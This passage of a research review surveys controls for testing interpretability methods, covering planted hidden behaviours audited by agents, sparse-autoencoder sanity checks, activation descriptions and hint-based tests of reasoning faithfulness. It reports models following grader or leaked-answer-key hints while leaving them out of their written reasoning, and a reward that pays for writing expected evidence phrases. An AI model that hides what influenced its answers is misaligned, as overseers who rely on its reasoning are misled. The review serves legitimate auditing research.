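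One response is to plant the behavior in several different ways. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its runs on the easiest of the four model types and 22.2% on the hardest, so a study with only one type could have reached a very different conclusion depending on the type it used. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that the interpretability of a planted behavior depends strongly on the training method.

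*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that planting a behavior in a model can also damage it, and proposes checking that the model still has its general knowledge, chats normally and reasons in its usual style. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested 80 models that another group had trained to follow a secret rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded only a "yes" or "no", and one of these models gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Another group's models had habits such as a preference about baking cakes, and some had begun to repeat themselves in ordinary conversation.

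This damage can make a behavior harder to find. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activity in a middle layer directly into the words it would predict. Across 19 of the models with planted habits, the logit lens revealed the habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The sample was only 19 small models with three habits among them, and the training methods differed in other ways too. But the result suggests that some poor scores for interpretability tools reflect damage to the models.

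Their remedy is to train from pairs of better and worse answers instead of from examples alone, and then to average the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

A smaller q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behavior. They used the method to plant biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They again found that auditors' success varied with how well a model had kept its normal abilities.

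A more direct response is to study behavior that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for odd responses and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 described a short function, randomNum(max, min), and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

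The measured effect of an edit can serve as a reference for testing explanations without an expert or a planted mechanism, as moving the P wave would for an ECG network. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the target model's behavior. In some runs, the agent could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's activity in words. None of these three tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two target models. The result held for agents from three companies and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

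The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why such tools do better on planted behaviors. A planted secret shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can spot it by looking for something out of place. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt, among many other things that the model represents.

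This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviors may not carry over to other behaviors, but it has limits. The agent could only read the model's activity, because intervening on it would come close to running the edit. The study also covers only behaviors that a clean edit to the prompt can explain, and a researcher could simply make that edit. And the contrast with planted behaviors is weaker than it seems, since sparse autoencoders were of little use in most of Sheshadri and colleagues' audits too.

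The tasks also differ, since auditors of planted models have to discover an unknown behavior, while this agent already knew the behavior and had to predict what would change it. The tools might fail at prediction even when the behavior is planted, and researchers could check by giving the agent the same task on planted models. If the tools helped there, their earlier failure was probably due to the behaviors' natural origin. Otherwise, it was probably due to the prediction task.

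## Convincing explanations that do not depend on the model

A raw ECG can match a cardiologist's mask without any network. Similarly, a label for a language model's internal feature, a description of its activity or its written reasoning may sound right because it fits the text or the subject, regardless of what the model did. Researchers can test for this by removing the model's contribution, or changing it in a known way, and seeing whether the explanation changes too.

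### Labels for features

A sparse autoencoder can turn a language model's activity into tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore have language models write and score the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 texts on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
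3. Assemble 100 test texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 that don't.
4. Give a second copy of the language model the description and ask it which texts activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers, so 0.5 is chance. A high score means the label predicts when the feature is active. As with the protein annotations, a high score doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses the feature.

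In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on models that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained new autoencoders on the randomized models' activity and had a language model label 100 features from each. In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped.

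A further control suggests why. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding, the vector a language model starts from, with new random noise every time the word occurred, the label scores fell to about chance. Without that noise, a randomized network gives a word the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on a particular word, such as "Tuesday". The label "the word Tuesday" would be correct, but it would describe the text and not anything the network had learned.

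Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. If p_v is the share of the activity that falls on word v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_v · log₂ p_v

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 3 for a feature that responds equally to eight words. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the features there were more abstract. In the randomized models, most features kept responding to one or a few words. The label scores did not show this difference between the trained and randomized models.

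Autoencoders could still be finding meaningful structure in trained models despite this result, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Randomized versions of the smallest Pythia models had lower label scores than the trained versions, and earlier research on one-layer transformers found a clear gap between trained and random models. Autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and shuffling ESM-2's weights eliminated the features that matched complex biological concepts. The random-weights control seems to matter most when a label could refer to a single word, and less when the model has to compute the concept from several inputs.

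### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline gave each feature a fixed random direction, and another gave it a fixed random rule for when to be active. In a third, called soft-frozen, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table compares the baselines with fully trained autoencoders. The soft-frozen baseline generally came closest to the trained ones.

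| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activity reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders in general.

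The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, however. A direction d with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8 · r + 0.6 · u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so the feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction. In the model they mainly studied, whose activity has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore learn a great deal.

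The stricter baselines did worse. With completely random directions, the autoencoder reproduced only 58% of the variation and had an editing score between 0.57 and 0.62. The label score depends only on when a feature is active, so the relevant baseline for labels is the one with a random rule for activity. About 30% of that baseline's features scored above 0.7, while the average for a fully trained autoencoder was 0.90. Label scores can therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from a random one, though they may not distinguish a trained language model from a random one.

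Korznikov and colleagues' known-answer test is harder to dismiss. They generated 100-dimensional artificial activity by combining 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time. Some features were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so that version of the task was solvable. Another design found only three of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activity well without finding the features that generated it. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, whereas features in a real model probably don't.

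Another useful check is to repeat training with a different random seed. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learned different features. Reseeded ECG networks may themselves have learned different things, but here the language model stays the same, so the differences must come from the autoencoders.

### Descriptions of a model's activity

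Some methods have one language model describe another's activity in words, without using features. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them. Patchscopes inserts the target model's activity at one word into the describing model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describing model to answer questions about the target's activity at all the words.

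Researchers had tested both methods with factual questions. For example, the target reads a text about the United States, and the describing model has to name the country's currency from the target's activity. Li and colleagues added a control in which the describing model received the original text and the question but none of the activity. The table gives the average accuracy on six kinds of question, with each model describing a copy of itself.

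| | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than using the text alone. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the target's activity. An ordinary copy of Llama that read only the reconstruction answered about 64% of the questions correctly, as many as LIT did. A describing model could therefore do well by recovering the prompt and answering the question from its own knowledge.

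These results show that the questions are a poor test, but they don't show that the methods ignore the target's activity. To test the methods themselves, Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and trained only the target on these texts. They made three versions of the texts. In one, each person's attributes fit the stereotype their name suggests. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they invented the attributes too. The table gives the accuracy for Llama on each person's country of origin.

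| | Fits the stereotype | Shuffled | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Name and question alone | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The shuffled version is the most informative. The correct answers are real countries, which the describing model can name but can no longer guess from the person's name. The model's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. The zeros for invented countries are weaker evidence, because a model has little reason to produce a name it has never seen.

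Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment, so that the describing model had learned about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful description should contain none of the facts. But LIT gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. Still, a fluent description of what the target knows may partly reflect what the describing model knows.

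These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, and newer methods may do better. In the audits of hidden behaviors, an activation oracle helped an agent find a bias that rarely showed up in chats with the model. This would be hard to explain if the oracle had relied only on the text.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

In 2023, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of the reasoning that models write before they answer. They added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers even though the explanations never mentioned them. Later experiments follow four steps:

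1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgment rate is

Rate = (switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Someone who read only the reasoning from step 2 might find an orderly argument for the wrong option and see nothing missing. The comparison with step 1 suggests that the hint changed the answer. This test changes one known part of the input, as moving the P wave does in an ECG.

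In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each word explained little of the difference in rates.

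| What the hint tells the model | Switches | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4 |

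These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. For the table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also tried a procedure that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as acknowledgment. That raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place among the models to first. The two procedures give different results because a model can mention the professor, write that it will work out the answer independently, and still give the professor's option. Young did not check either procedure against human judgments.

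Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and any change to a prompt can change a model's answer. Moving the hinted option to the top of the list, the weakest of Young's six kinds of hint, was followed by 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table were also accidental, and the reasoning behind them didn't acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt would measure how often accidental switches happen.

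Differences in method also make it hard to compare studies. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge's standard was broader and the model may have changed.

A model can acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of the final answer, which is the part a user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the two separately and reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 switches, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Young found a similar gap and interprets it as models suppressing what they had recognized. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a final answer is usually a summary that leaves out much of the reasoning. It would help to know whether answers omit hints more often than they omit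 other considerations that affected the choice.

Models trained to reason at length seem to acknowledge hints more often than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models without this training rarely mentioned the cues that had influenced them, although results varied greatly between cues. Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also matter. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young's own hints all pointed to wrong answers, so the rates Young measured may not apply to helpful hints.

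Even a rate of 100% would show only that the model mentions the planted influence in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks, so the written steps seem to matter much more for some answers than for others. Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can help monitor a model even when it isn't fully faithful, because it may correlate with the behavior the monitor is looking for. Young discusses both studies.

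### When cardiologists grade the text

ECG-R1 is a language model that takes an ECG as a signal or an image and writes a six-step analysis followed by a diagnosis. In *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four cardiologists rated the written interpretations of 100 recordings on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Accuracy | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | 4.34 | 4.48 |
| PULSE | 3.97 | 3.34 |
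| GEM | 3.89 | 4.03 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2.83 | 2.80 |

On the accuracy scale, cardiologists rate whether the text contains medical errors. On the reasoning scale, they rate whether its argument from the ECG to the diagnosis is one a clinician would make. Both are sensible criteria for a doctor who wants a reliable report, but they apply to the text and not to how the model reached its diagnosis. Suppose ECG-R1 recognized AV block from the width of the QRS complex but then wrote, correctly, that the PR interval was 220 ms. A cardiologist would have no reason to lower either rating.

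The training makes this possibility worth taking seriously. ECG-R1 first learned from analyses that another language model had written according to a textbook procedure. Jin and colleagues then rewarded it for correct diagnoses and for including the expected evidence. For each step, the evidence reward was

r = (expected phrases that appear in the step) / (all expected phrases for the step)

A model earns this reward by writing the phrases, whether or not its diagnosis depends on them.

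Jin and colleagues also trained a version without the evidence reward. It scored 79.96 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 80.29 for the full version, but its score for citing valid evidence from particular leads was 4.72 rather than 5.81. Its analyses also became shorter during training. The amount of evidence in the text could therefore change with little effect on diagnostic accuracy. This resembles the penalty that moved saliency maps onto the garment without making the networks rely on it much more. The comparison doesn't show that the written reasoning is unfaithful, because the model may still have used the evidence without writing it down.

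Language models often grade explanations in place of doctors. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) points out that a judge that never sees the ECG can assess whether an explanation is medically plausible, but not whether it is true of the recording. In its tests, models could identify which findings a diagnosis requires but could not locate them in the signal. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, check an explanation's description of the signal separately from its reasoning. Their system writes code to verify the described patterns in the raw signal, and compares the reasoning from those patterns with a database of clinical criteria.

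This would catch an invented PR interval but not a correct one that played no part in the diagnosis. To test for that, researchers could shorten the interval in the recording and check whether both the text and the diagnosis change. They could also change "220 ms" to "160 ms" in the model's written analysis and let the model continue. If it still diagnosed AV block, the diagnosis would not depend on the written measurement.

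### Testing against random models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to respond to human emotions. This false result came from a standard analysis that ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI models has the same problem, since many methods find plausible explanations even in random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against models that lack the mechanism it describes.

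For example, researchers can apply the same method to a trained model and to B randomized copies, and measure how well each explanation fits. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomized copies matches the trained model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test doesn't have to take much compute, because some controls randomize only one block of the network or rotate its activity at a single layer. None of these controls requires retraining the model.

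Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes, comparing each with probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. At every layer of BERT, a probe for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but it was never significantly better than probes on the randomized copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. A probe that predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia's activity accounted for about 45% of the variation before the first layer, where the model has only looked up the embeddings. By the last layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on the randomized copies.

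The test measures how much information about the concept the trained layers add. A layer can fail the test and still contain information about the concept, because much of that information is already in the words and survives the random layers.

Passing the test doesn't prove an explanation right, either. A network that has learned a shortcut isn't random, so an explanation that misses the shortcut could still outperform explanations of the randomized copies. To test whether an explanation detects the shortcut, a better control is a network trained without it, as in the watermark experiments. More generally, the comparison model should lack the specific thing the explanation is supposed to reveal.

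Méloux and colleagues consider random baselines a low bar and see a deeper problem in the number of explanations that can fit the same model. In their example, a model copies its input into two internal values, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1:

| Experiment | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
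| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either A or B alone does not change the model's normal output, so a researcher who removed them one at a time could conclude that the model uses neither. An explanation that includes only A or only B reproduces that output perfectly. Setting either one to 1 when the input is 0 shows that it does affect the output. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which of the many possible interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.

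Méloux and colleagues argue that many improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. This is their reply to researchers who would rather develop better methods than add statistical requirements. They exempt two kinds of work from such requirements: exploratory research, which is meant to generate hypotheses, and studies of whether people find an explanation useful.

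The main controls for ECG saliency maps all have counterparts for language models:

| Control | For an ECG network | For a language model | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | Use the raw recording as the map | Give the describing model the text without the activity, as Li and colleagues did | The score stays about as high |
| Random weights | Randomize the network and compute the map again | Train an autoencoder on a randomized model, as Heap and colleagues did | The map or the label scores hardly change |
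| Reseeding | Train the network again from new starting weights | Train the autoencoder again on the same model | The explanations differ |
| Perturbation and ablation | Replace the highest-ranked points or move the P wave | Remove a feature, add a hint or alter the written reasoning | The output doesn't change as the explanation predicts, or the reasoning omits the hint |
| Known-answer cases | Predict the height of a wave or plant an artifact | Use artificial features, invented biographies or planted words | The explanation misses what the researchers built in |
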